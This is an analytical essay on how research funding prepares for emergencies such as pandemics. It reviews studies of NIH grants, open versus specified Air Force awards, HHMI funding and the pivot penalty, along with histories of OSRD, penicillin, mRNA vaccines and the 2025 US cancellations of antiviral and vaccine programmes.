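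Such links don't show what would have happened without the money. NIH and companies tend to be drawn to the same promising-looking fields, so NIH funding and company activity could rise together even if neither affected the other. Azoulay and colleagues tried to address this problem in 2019. Committees of scientists score the applications, but the separate institutes of NIH decide which to fund, so some areas of research receive a windfall that has little to do with their promise. By comparing areas that received these windfalls with areas that didn't, they estimated that an extra $10 million from NIH leads to 2.3 additional patents by private companies.

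About half of those patents were for diseases outside the main area of the institute that funded the research. This is one of the more useful results for preparedness because it is a counterfactual estimate, and it suggests that research is often useful outside the area its funder had in mind, even when the funder is organised around particular diseases. It doesn't show that funders should ignore diseases, since most NIH research has some medical purpose and the study didn't compare it with research that had none.

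More research also doesn't necessarily lead to more finished treatments. Sampat cites a 2012 study by Margaret Blume-Kohout that compared NIH spending on 67 groups of diseases with the number of drugs in human trials. Higher spending was associated with many more drugs entering early trials, but she found no robust effect on the number reaching the last stage. She acknowledges that other factors could drive both the spending and the trials. If the pattern is real, research increases the number of drugs entering trials, but something else, perhaps money for large trials, limits how many reach the last stage.

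### If NIH had been 40 per cent smaller

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40 per cent. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarises a study of what such a cut would have done in the past, which he, Azoulay, Li and Sampat published in *Science* that September. The economists used reviewers' scores to identify the grants NIH considered least important. They labelled the bottom 40 per cent of grants from 1980 to 2007 "at risk" and searched for them in the patents of 557 drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023.

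Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the results as counts:

| Link between the drug's patents and NIH | Drugs, out of 557 |
|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges NIH money | 40 |
| A patent acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 |
| A patent cites a paper that NIH helped to fund | 331 |
| A patent cites a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 |
| At least a quarter of the citations are to papers from at-risk grants | 65 |

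The 286 drugs don't show that more than half of new drugs depended on research that the cut would have removed, which is what newspapers mostly reported. Suppose that each drug's patents cite four NIH papers at random and that 40 per cent of all such papers came from at-risk grants. The chance that at least one of the four came from an at-risk grant is then 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. The actual share was 286 out of 331, or 86 per cent. That is about what one would expect if patents each cited a handful of NIH papers, whether or not any of the papers mattered.

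The economists acknowledge in MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* that a citation doesn't prove that nobody could have developed the drug without the research, which is why they added the stricter test of a quarter of the citations. That test has no special justification either, but the 65 drugs that pass it, about 12 per cent, seem a more sensible basis for discussion than the 286. Azoulay says in Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* that people should take the analysis seriously even if they don't take it literally.

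Even the larger figure may be too low, because patents cite recent work and rarely the earlier research it built on. Good Science Project points out that patents on the first treatments to use the gene-editing method CRISPR don't cite the 1992 research it came from. Brian Druker, who developed the leukaemia drug Gleevec, told Fierce Biotech that the drug depended on the discovery of cancer-causing genes, on ways of staining chromosomes and mapping genes to them, and on several other advances. A search of Gleevec's patents would find only some of these.

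The study also assumes that nobody else would have paid for the at-risk research. Companies, charities and foreign governments might have funded some of it, and other scientists might have made the same discoveries a few years later. The lowest-scoring grants are probably worth less than average, since Sampat reports strong evidence that NIH's scores predict how many papers and patents a grant will produce. Azoulay and Sampat have both received NIH money.

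This study covers only small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, because regulators list the patents for those. They don't list patents for vaccines or diagnostic tests, so neither of the products in the two case histories could have appeared in it. The best data on the uses of research therefore leave out the two things that mattered most in the early response to COVID-19.

### Why the totals differ so much

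Cleary, Jackson and colleagues found in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* that the NIH had funded research related to 354 of the 356 drugs in their sample, which American regulators approved from 2010 to 2019. The two exceptions were a chelating agent, which binds metals, and a laxative. The researchers estimated the total NIH funding at $187 billion by searching for every earlier publication that mentioned either the drug or its target, the molecule in the body on which the drug acts. They classified research on the drug as applied and research that mentioned only the target as basic.

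The target searches turned up 1.9 million publications, compared with 229,000 for the drugs. NIH had spent an average of about $52 million on research on each drug, but $1.34 billion on each new target. Nearly all of the total therefore depends on the decision to count everything about the target, including work that no drug developer ever read. When 99 per cent of drugs pass a test, passing it is weak evidence of which research they needed. 83 per cent of the money counts as basic partly because papers that don't mention the drug are defined as basic, and a paper can't mention a drug that nobody has invented yet, even if its authors were looking for one.

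Cleary and colleagues also left out vaccines, but their method helps explain why estimates of the public money behind the mRNA vaccines can differ so much. The $337 million that Lalani and colleagues counted covers only direct funding. A search in the style of Cleary and colleagues would add the public funding for all published research on coronavirus spikes and mRNA, and the total would probably run to billions. Both figures are reasonable, but the first measures the cost of developing some inventions and the second measures the size of the scientific field around them.

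Both totals understate the cost of research as an option, because preparing for an unknown emergency also means funding research on emergencies that don't happen. A funder in 2000 who wanted a coronavirus vaccine in 2020 couldn't have paid for only the $337 million of research that turned out to matter.

### Measured lags

In Hindsight's sample, basic research aimed at an assigned problem was used in a weapon after about nine years, while some of the undirected research took 20 years or more. In TRACES, undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the invention. Grant and colleagues found a lag of about 17 years for the care of newborns. Azoulay expects the effects of a cut in NIH's budget to begin about 15 years later and then grow.

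These numbers measure different things, and most of them are too low as a guide to how long a new grant will take. A backward study includes only research that somebody has already used, so its average leaves out slow research that may be used later. Hindsight could hardly have found a lag of more than about 20 years, because its teams didn't look any further back. Of the 101 promising findings, 96 still had no licensed use after about two decades, so their lags are unknown.

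Even so, the difference between a lag of nine years and one of 20 matters a lot for some emergencies. In the formula from the worked example, the longer lag reduces the value of the research by about 42 per cent if the yearly chance of the emergency is 2 per cent, and divides it by about 16 if the yearly chance is 20 per cent. In the second case, undirected research would have to be 16 times as likely to produce something relevant, or 16 times as useful, to be worth the same money, and these studies give no evidence that it is.

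Directed research is also slow. Sherwin and Isenson found that even highly applied work often needed five to ten years before engineers could fit it into a large system. An emergency can shorten this, as it did for the vaccines, but mainly by speeding up trials and manufacturing. If an emergency is likely within five years, most of the science that will help probably exists already, so paying people to find and combine it may do more good than funding new research.

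## Comparisons of open and directed funding, and of researchers who changed subject

Economists have to compare similar people who received different kinds of funding, because the history of a successful product can't show whether the same money would have done better spent another way. They have made such comparisons for Air Force contracts and American biomedical research, though not to study emergencies. Other researchers have measured what happens to scientists' work when they change subject, as many did in 2020.

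### Letting firms choose the topic

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small firms to develop new technology. The Air Force traditionally used the programme to ask for particular products, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two kinds of competition, which ran at the same time.

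The economists compared winners with losers from the same competition, because different firms enter each kind of competition and comparing the winners directly would have been misleading. Three evaluators score each proposal, and the budget determines how far down the ranking the awards go. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards before.

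| Effect of winning on the firm's chance of | Open topic | Specified topic |
|---|---|---|
| A later defence contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points | No effect |
| A patent | Up 8.9 points | Possibly lower |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | Probably higher |

The open awards did better even though they were smaller. They paid about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months under the directed awards. If the estimate for contracts is right, the Air Force gained one extra supplier for about every nine open awards, which together cost about $440,000 before any follow-up funding. The estimate has a wide margin of error, though it held up when the economists varied the analysis.

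The open competition also attracted different firms, which were more likely to have venture capital already. But 507 firms had applied for specified topics before entering the open competition, and among these an open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the specified programme, winners in loosely worded topics later patented more than winners in narrow ones. Howell and colleagues conclude that openness itself helped, because firms knew of technologies that the Air Force didn't know to ask for.

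This is good evidence against specifying products too narrowly, but it is weaker evidence about preparedness. The programme pays for applied development, and every applicant hoped to sell something to the military. Many were adapting products they already meant to sell to private customers. The economists also counted any later defence contract as adoption, even if it was for a different technology. Open competitions therefore look like a good way to find out what firms can already do, which a government needs to know when an emergency begins. But they may add little new knowledge beforehand.

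Specified topics don't always fail. In an earlier study, Howell found strong benefits from similar awards by the Department of Energy, whose topics are somewhat broader. The Air Force's poor results may partly reflect its habit of funding the same firms repeatedly. In 2019, only about a quarter of the Defense Department's winners had won no award in the previous three years, compared with about half of the Department of Energy's. Two of the authors had ties to the military. Rathje works for the Air Force, and Howell did the research as an unpaid government employee at the Defense Department.

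### Letting scientists change their plans

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and strongly advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money, spent almost all his effort on the third project, and in 2007 shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison between two funders.

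The NIH's standard grant pays for a described project, usually for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, selects people instead of projects. It supports them for five years at a time, usually renews at least once, and is fairly lenient at the first review. If it drops someone, it keeps paying for two more years. Its scientists can abandon a failing idea immediately, without asking permission.

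HHMI chooses scientists who are already outstanding, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to those who most resembled HHMI's choices. According to *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a post on the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours, the economists followed the work of 73 HHMI scientists and 393 prizewinners through 2006. The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also produced 35 per cent more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

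HHMI's scientists had 35 per cent more flops but also published 39 per cent more papers, so their flop rate hardly changed, while the share of their papers in the top 1 per cent rose by about 41 per cent. Flexible funding may therefore have made great successes more common without making failures more common, but the figures would look the same if HHMI had simply picked better scientists. The economists treat the extra flops as a sign that HHMI's scientists took more risks, but the papers' keywords are better evidence of this, because they were more novel than the comparison group's and changed more after the appointment.

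Nobody assigned the funding at random, and weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. HHMI's scientists may also have had more money or attracted better students, and other researchers may have cited them more because of the institute's prestige. Azoulay and colleagues discuss these explanations but can't fully rule them out.

The comparison tests whether scientists do better when they can change their plans. It doesn't compare undirected with directed research, because scientists also propose their own topics for the NIH's standard grants. The freedom to change plans matters in an emergency, since a laboratory with flexible funding can turn to the new problem at once, as groups at the Oxford centre did in 2020. But the study measured citations in ordinary years, and a scientist who writes more highly cited papers isn't necessarily quicker to help in a crisis.

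The figure for top papers is still the more relevant one for a funder buying options. When an emergency comes, such a funder can pay to develop only the best results, so it should prefer a way of funding that produces more of them, even if it also produces some extra failures. This assumes that the most-cited results are also the most useful in an emergency. Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper is a reason to doubt that, because hardly anyone telephoned about it for years.

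Public funders also find this kind of freedom hard to maintain. Sampat recounts that Congressman Lawrence Fountain complained in the early 1960s that the NIH let scientists change approved projects as they liked. The NIH's budget fell in 1964 after years of growth, and the agency responded with new rules and paperwork. Fountain wanted to know what the public was paying for, which is difficult to say when scientists can change the purpose of their funding. He had hardly claimed that the research itself was bad.

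### What a named disease buys

Most NIH institutes are named after diseases or parts of the body, but the research they fund often leads to patents for other diseases. In the 2019 study of NIH windfalls by Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, about half of the extra private patents were for diseases outside the funding institute's main area, or roughly one such patent for every $9 million of extra funding. To find them, the economists used an algorithm to identify papers related to the funded research in a medical database, then searched all disease areas for patents that cited any of those papers.

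Half is a large share of patents to fall outside the funded disease area, but it is well below the 95 per cent that would do so if patents fell at random across 20 areas of equal size. This suggests that naming a disease does steer research. A disease programme therefore seems to work as directed research for one disease and, less reliably, as an option on others, which makes the choice between directed and undirected funding less stark than Bush and Kilgore made it.

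The value of such a programme as an option against a *new* disease is harder to judge. Companies file patents where they expect customers, and a treatment for an unknown disease has none. The windfall study also averages over everything the NIH funds, much of which is basic research even though many of the institutes are named after diseases. Sampat calls the calculation of the share rough.

The NIH has also funded research on problems it specified more tightly. By the 1950s some institutes were doing this through contracts, which funded the Framingham Heart Study and a programme to find cancer drugs, among other work. In 1965 reviewers led by Dean Wooldridge complained that the contract research was of "considerably more variable" quality than research funded by ordinary grants. But a congressional investigation in 1976 found that the NIH's peer reviewers were strongly biased towards basic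 science and disdained applied research. If so, scientists who shared that bias could easily have underrated the contracts, and their opinion can't replace a count of what each kind of research achieved.

### The pivot penalty

A funder that names a new topic also has to get people to work on it. The NIH tries to do this by publishing requests for applications on specific subjects, and the economist Kyle Myers studied the cost of moving scientists to those subjects in a 2020 paper. Apart from the money, the quality of research suffers if the scientists who move do worse work than those already in the field. That loss is hard to avoid in an emergency, because many people have to move at once.

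*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss in millions of papers and patents. It compared the journals a scientist cited in each new paper with those the same scientist had cited before. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if the lists have no journals in common. For example, a scientist who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has a pivot of 0.5.

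A paper's impact fell steeply as the size of the pivot increased. Hill and colleagues call this the *pivot penalty*. They found it in nearly every field, among junior and senior scientists, and under different funding and collaboration arrangements. It has grown over the past five decades. After larger pivots, scientists were less likely to get their work published, and inventors' patents had less effect on the market.

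The scientists who move may be the ones whose work is already going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked at events that scientists didn't choose. When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists who had built on it may have to change direction. The penalty appeared for these scientists too. This is fairly convincing evidence that moving itself causes some of the penalty, although a retraction also discredits some of what those scientists thought they knew, which could hurt their later papers even if they hadn't moved.

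COVID-19 drew scientists to a subject instead of pushing them away from one, and the penalty was again larger for those whose earlier work was further from the new subject. These scientists had more choice about whether to move, so the pandemic is a weaker test of cause and effect, but it is the only one of these comparisons that comes from an actual emergency.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, arranged one evaluation of an earlier version of the paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the evaluator praised the data but thought the paper did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested that the penalty might partly reflect the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

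The objection about timing seems right for science in general, because a scientist's first paper in a new subject may be weak and the fifth excellent. The objection matters less in an emergency, when there may not be time for a fifth paper. The objection about journals is more serious, because a doctor who moves from heart disease to infections may go on citing the same general medical journals and so hardly seem to have changed subject.

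Some of the penalty may come from the people who judge newcomers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants for doctoral programmes face a penalty for changing discipline, even though they have little expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of this penalty. But the switchers who were admitted were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work, so admissions committees may have had good reason to doubt them.

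Changing subject can also increase a scientist's impact. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines how scientists fared as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, transformed their fields. Those who stayed closest to their earlier work had less impact (a "rigidity penalty"), and impact kept rising as scientists moved further away. This may be because deep learning made much of the older expertise less valuable, whereas knowledge of coronaviruses suddenly became more valuable in 2020. Scientists also had years to learn deep learning but only months to learn virology. If so, the pivot penalty should be worst in sudden emergencies that existing specialists already understand fairly well.

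### Whether a varied stock of researchers is insurance

If researchers do worse when they move far from their subject, some need to be working near a problem before it becomes an emergency. Nobody knows which problems will become emergencies, so Hill and colleagues infer that having researchers in many different subjects is a form of insurance. This may be the best modern version of Bush's case for a reserve of scientists, and it is based on much more data than his was.

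However, the COVID-19 data rate papers by the standing of the journals that published them, because the papers were too recent to have collected many citations. This doesn't measure how much the research helped in the pandemic. An engineer who worked out how to ventilate a hospital ward might have published in a minor journal or not at all, and a paper in a famous journal might not have changed what any doctor did. Journal editors may also prefer authors they know, which would lower newcomers' results even if their work was just as useful.

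Suppose nevertheless that the penalty applies to usefulness. A funder has 100 researchers, and an emergency will require expertise in one of ten equally likely subjects. A specialist in the right subject contributes 1 unit of useful work, and someone who switches from another subject contributes 0.3. The funder can put all 100 researchers in one subject or ten in each.

If everyone is in one subject, there is a 10 per cent chance of getting 100 units and a 90 per cent chance of getting 30, which averages 37. If the funder spreads them out, there are always 10 specialists and 90 newcomers, who also contribute 37. Variety removes the risk but doesn't raise the average. It becomes worth more on average only if the first few units of work matter more than the later ones, which is likely, because a second good vaccine usually adds less than the first. One simple way to represent this is to value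 the work at its square root:

| Assumption | All 100 in one subject | Ten in each subject |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit of work counts equally | 37 | 37 |
| Later units count for less | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Later units count for less, and newcomers contribute nothing | 1.0 | 3.2 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the insurance argument depends on how much newcomers can do. Variety adds about 3 per cent to the value if newcomers can do nearly a third as much as specialists, and more than triples it if they can do nothing useful. The case for variety is therefore strongest in subjects where newcomers can do almost nothing at first, perhaps because the work needs a high-security laboratory or years of practice with an unusual animal.

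Some foresight changes the answer considerably. If one of the ten subjects has a 50 per cent chance of being the one needed, putting everyone in it gives an average of 65 units under the first assumption, compared with 37 from an even spread. Concentrating also does better than the even spread under the other two assumptions. A funder with a good guess about which subject the next emergency will require should probably concentrate people there, but keep some elsewhere in case the guess is wrong.

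A funder can also get variety from directed research, by listing ten subjects and paying for a team in each. The laboratories closest to the COVID-19 problem in 2020 had mostly been working on HIV, RSV and MERS, often because a health agency wanted a vaccine. Scientists who choose freely may also crowd into the same fashionable subjects and neglect an unfashionable virus. But a list can include only subjects that somebody has thought of, and nobody would have put the bacteria of Yellowstone's hot springs on a list of preparations for a pandemic. The pivot penalty is a reason to spread researchers across subjects, but it doesn't determine whether the scientists or the funder should choose the subjects.

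### What a direct test would require

None of these studies tests whether undirected or directed research is more useful in an emergency when equal sums are spent on each. Howell and colleagues compared open and specified topics, but they studied product development in ordinary years. The HHMI study compared two ways of funding scientists who chose their own topics. The windfall study followed money into other diseases but had no comparison group of undirected grants. Hill and colleagues studied people who changed subject, regardless of who had funded them.

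A direct test would be difficult even for a government willing to assign grants at random. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 undirected grants produces something relevant to the next emergency, and that 2 in 1,000 directed grants do. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 23,500 grants of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At $2 million each, the grants would cost $94 billion. The experimenters would then have to wait for an emergency, and they would learn about only that one, which might happen to suit one kind of research.

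A cheaper approach would be to apply the windfall method to an emergency that has already happened. Economists could identify areas of research that received unplanned extra money before 2020, and check whether those areas contributed more to the COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments than similar areas that received none. That would give a counterfactual estimate for one pandemic. If the records distinguish grants on topics the NIH named from grants on topics the scientists proposed, economists could estimate the effect of each type separately, though there might be too few useful contributions to tell the effects apart with any confidence.

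## Records of emergency programmes: what they drew on and what had lapsed

The studies of grants and of scientists who changed subject come almost entirely from ordinary years. The records of emergency programmes are less tidy, but they show which existing knowledge people used when they had no time to start afresh, and what they found missing. The best-documented programme is OSRD, the office through which Vannevar Bush directed American wartime research.

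### What OSRD did with earlier science

OSRD began in June 1940 as a committee of eight people. By the end of the war it had signed over 2,500 contracts worth $536 million, or about $7.5 billion in 2020 dollars (Gross and Sampat 2021, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*). Most of the money went to applied work because, Gross and Sampat report, OSRD's leaders thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

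Radar suited this approach. Physicists already knew how to send out radio waves and detect their reflections, but their equipment for very high frequencies was too primitive to be useful in war. In 1940 a British mission brought the key component, the cavity magnetron, to the United States. OSRD's radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people, and by 1943 much of its work had shifted to engineering, production and deployment.

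Nuclear fission was different, because scientists had discovered it only in 1938–39. OSRD therefore paid universities to do the basic physics, on the chance of an enormous payoff. It spent $19 million on fission research, compared with $28 million on radar up to April 1943. The first bomb exploded in a test in July 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery. Germany, whose rival programme had been the reason for the hurry, had already surrendered. A government can evidently start basic research during an emergency and get a result, if the emergency lasts for years and money is hardly a constraint. Research that takes years would be little help against a pandemic that does much of its damage in the first year.

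Much of what we know about OSRD comes from people who ran it. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, warn that these accounts may reflect the writers' policy aims. Bush, for example, was arguing for peacetime basic research when he praised the prewar stock of knowledge. The malaria programme is a useful check because we can compare the drugs it developed with the drug soldiers actually took.

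Japan seized Java in 1942, which cut off nearly all the American supply of quinine, the standard malaria treatment. OSRD supported research on over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best-known result, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a German drug sold before the war, which they disliked for its side effects. In 1943 researchers established that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to take it, and by 1944 malaria had fallen sharply. Testing an old drug helped more in the time available than searching for a new one, much as with dexamethasone in 2020.

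However, chloroquine became a very important treatment after the war. Gross and Sampat's *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* describes the medical programme's wartime results as "mixed" but finds that the research areas it supported grew rapidly afterwards. Some of OSRD's directed medical research therefore contributed more to Bush's stock of knowledge than to the war.

### Penicillin

In 1929 Alexander Fleming reported that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later, Howard Florey and Ernest Chain's laboratory at Oxford purified the active substance, penicillin, so that doctors could test it. The Oxford group couldn't make enough for human trials, and British drug companies couldn't help in wartime, so Florey went to the United States in 1941. Twelve years after Fleming's report, researchers had a promising molecule but no practical way to produce it.

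Florey's request went to a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which had experience of growing mould. Work began on 15 July 1941, the day after the visitors from Oxford arrived, according to USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*. According to another USDA account, the laboratory raised yields tenfold by feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a milling by-product familiar to agricultural researchers but little known in medical research. Adding milk sugar doubled the yield again. The researchers also learned to grow the mould throughout deep, aerated vats instead of only on a surface, and found a much better strain on a rotting cantaloupe from a Peoria market.

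None of these steps looks as though it needed a war or a large budget, and somebody could probably have taken most of them in the 1930s. But they weren't enough to supply an army. By March 1942 American companies had made only enough penicillin to treat one patient. HistoryNet gives the later yearly output, and one patient needed about a million units:

| Year | American output (billion units) | Patients it could treat |
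|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,633 | 1.6 million |
| 1945 | 7,052 | 7.1 million |

OSRD contributed to this increase mostly by coordinating other people's work. It persuaded reluctant companies to take part, passed technical information between them and arranged competition-law waivers so that they could cooperate. It also organised clinical tests that produced reports on over 10,000 patients. The companies paid for their own work on production methods. A separate agency, the War Production Board, recruited 20 of them to build large plants and helped with materials, expertise and some money. The price of treating one patient fell from about $200 to under $10. By D-Day in June 1944 there was enough penicillin for all the Allied wounded, as MIT Technology Review recounts.

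OSRD put its research effort into making penicillin synthetically, which Bush and others had thought was the best way to produce large quantities. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture took part, but they did not succeed during the war. Pursuing synthesis and fermentation in parallel was sensible insurance, since nobody knew in 1941 which would work. But it may also have slowed fermentation, the approach that succeeded, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make worthless.

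Fleming's and Oxford's research and the wartime factories were all necessary for penicillin, so we can learn more from the dates than from trying to divide the credit. Nobody purified the drug for ten years, and it later took about three years to go from the first work in Peoria to the supply for D-Day. If a funder had paid for purification and better yields in the early 1930s, the army could have entered the war with a tested drug. Bush used penicillin as an argument for basic research, but the work most obviously missing before the war was development.

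### Vaccines without a market

*Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian, 2021) explains why vaccines against new diseases are especially likely to stall after the early research. A company can't be sure that people will still want the vaccine when it is finished. If doctors use it early enough to contain an outbreak, they need few doses, so the company sells little. Some diseases, possibly including Nipah virus and MERS, also cause outbreaks too small to test whether a vaccine works in an ordinary trial.

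Health authorities contained severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), an earlier coronavirus disease, so companies had no lasting market for a vaccine. Researchers kept studying coronaviruses and developed the stabilised spike. An early human trial of a MERS vaccine also provided safety data that let the Oxford team start large COVID-19 trials sooner. But when COVID-19 appeared, no vaccine against any human coronavirus had been licensed, so there was no established way to tell from a blood sample whether one was working. Governments and foundations created the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which coordinates money for vaccines that lack a lasting market, only after a large Ebola epidemic in 2014–2015. Regulators have since approved two Ebola vaccines.

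Work on SARS didn't lapse everywhere. Southern Research, a non-profit laboratory in Alabama, tested 100,000 compounds against the SARS virus in 2005 and another 100,000 in 2008, with money from the NIH's institute for infectious diseases. *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Rasmussen, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports that the laboratory received a vial of the new coronavirus on 3 March 2020, had a validated test for screening drugs against it within 30 days, and went on to support over 60 organisations.

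This account comes from the laboratory it describes, and a screening test is only the beginning of drug development. Still, it suggests how to maintain a capability when there is no emergency. Between coronavirus projects, the staff screened drugs against tuberculosis, influenza and many other infections, which kept them in practice and the high-security laboratory in use. Some of their materials needed hardly any upkeep. Infected cells they had frozen in 2012 still produced usable virus in 2023.

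### The American reversals of 2025

In 2022 the NIH used COVID-19 relief money to set up nine centres to develop antiviral drugs against the main types of virus that might cause a pandemic. Antivirals can help in the first months of a pandemic, while companies are still developing vaccines. The NIH expected to extend the centres by two years with another $600 million, but dropped that plan in late 2024, before the change of administration. On 24 March 2025 it ended the grants. Sumit Chanda, who ran the centre at the Scripps Research Institute, said the email arrived at 12:52 p.m. and the termination took effect at 5 p.m. (Walsh, 2025, *A Conversation with Sumit Chanda, Antiviral Drug Discovery Scientist*).

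Chanda summarised the stated reason for closing the centres as the pandemic being over, which is a poor reason because they were meant for the next one. The NIH later said it was concentrating on chronic disease, which is at least a coherent choice between priorities. Chanda estimated that taxpayers had already spent half a billion dollars on the programme.

Chanda's centre had a drug against Lassa fever that was safe and effective in mice, and he thought a couple more years could have been enough to finish developing it. Another centre had just completed laboratory and animal safety studies of a coronavirus drug. Chanda is naturally optimistic about his own projects, and many drugs that work in mice fail in people. The loss of staff is easier to establish. He had to dismiss about 40 per cent of his team, and many of them were on visas and left the country. The chemical structures of the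 unfinished drugs are still on record, but a new funder would have to assemble a team again.

The Department of Health and Human Services also cancelled work on mRNA vaccines. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the department ended a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases. In August it cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the largest direct funder in Lalani and colleagues' count. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA technology has more risks than benefits.

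Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave another reason in February 2026, saying that mRNA companies had made over $50 billion from their vaccines and "can fund their own research" (BioSpace, *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines*, 2026). This is reasonable for products that people will buy every year. On 5 August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, and within weeks Moderna and Merck announced good results from a large trial of a cancer vaccine (BioSpace, *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back*, 2026). Sales of such products would keep mRNA factories running and their staff in practice, as hospitals' everyday testing did for PCR.

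Makary's argument doesn't work for a vaccine against a flu pandemic that hasn't happened, because hardly anyone will buy it beforehand, so even a company with the money has little reason to develop it. Moderna's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company didn't plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed officials' growing opposition to immunisation. CEPI has given Moderna $54 million, about 7 per cent of the value of the cancelled contract. Drew Weissman told Undark that private money had filled very little of the gap overall.

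Meanwhile the NIH was still funding research on RNA vaccines. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, searched its database in late 2025 and found 178 active grants worth $1.65 billion. The earliest began in 1997, so the total isn't a yearly budget. Of the 75 grants on viruses, 53 concerned COVID-19 or HIV, and only six, worth $11 million, were for influenza alone. Another 46 grants, worth $512 million, were for general RNA technology that could be useful against many diseases.

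Chandrabhatla and colleagues didn't count money from outside the NIH and couldn't link the grants to particular products. Their figures and the cancelled contracts suggest that the United States had kept much of its research while ending many of the projects meant to turn it into vaccines. The research may be shrinking too. NIH officials reportedly encouraged scientists in March 2025 to remove references to mRNA vaccines from their applications, and CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026* reports a large fall in the number of NIH grants of all kinds. But the NIH awarded $1.9 billion to programmes funded for several years at once, so the amount of research may have fallen by less than the number of grants.

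### What it costs to keep the option usable

Advocates of funding research ahead of an emergency need to account for the years of waiting. The antiviral centres cost roughly $170 million a year. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 2 per cent, the average wait is 50 years, and sustaining that work until it was needed would cost over $8 billion. That is still small compared with the $11 trillion loss from COVID-19. But the benefit appears in only one year out of 50 on average, and in every other year a government can cut the programme without visible harm. Money voted in response to one pandemic is therefore an unreliable way to fund preparation for the next.

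Testing is another cost. Ed Griffen, who worked at the centre with the coronavirus drug, told Walsh that discovering drugs is cheap compared with developing them. Some of the development has to wait for an outbreak, because researchers can't show that a drug cures a disease until people have it. But they can do animal studies and small safety trials in advance, which saves time later, as the early MERS trial did. Public funders will usually have to pay for these studies. According to an economist at the US Government Accountability Office, companies have learned from COVID-19 that they can't charge a monopoly price for an antiviral in a pandemic.

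A government also needs somewhere to make the product. The old method was to build a factory for one drug and hope it was the right one. Monrad and colleagues point out that a factory for one mRNA vaccine can be adapted to make another, so a country can keep it busy with ordinary vaccines and switch it to a new one in an emergency. This makes spare capacity much cheaper, but only for emergencies such a vaccine can address.

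### Which fields to fund in normal times

All these costs are easier to justify if a funder knows roughly what to prepare for. That depends on whether anyone can reliably choose the right fields in normal times, which Gross and Sampat call the most important question. Their later survey, *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat 2022), discusses several other open questions but doesn't offer a method for choosing fields.

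Monrad and colleagues offer a partial answer for vaccines. They would fund *platforms*, methods such as mRNA that developers can adapt to a new disease by changing little more than the genetic sequence. They would also fund research on *prototype pathogens*, one or more representatives of each family of viruses known to infect people, because a close relative might cause a pandemic even if the representative never does. Work on yellow fever, dengue and related viruses sped up the first Zika vaccines, and work on MERS did the same for COVID-19 vaccines.

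This is a sensible plan, but the evidence for it comes from cases where the prototype turned out to help. Estimating how often prototypes help would require also counting the ones that didn't. One of the three authors worked for CEPI, which funds vaccine platforms. The plan can also guide funders only where someone can list the possible threats in advance. In 2023 the NIH identified eight families of viruses that could cause a pandemic, and four of them still had no approved antiviral two years later, so a funder could see where the gaps were.

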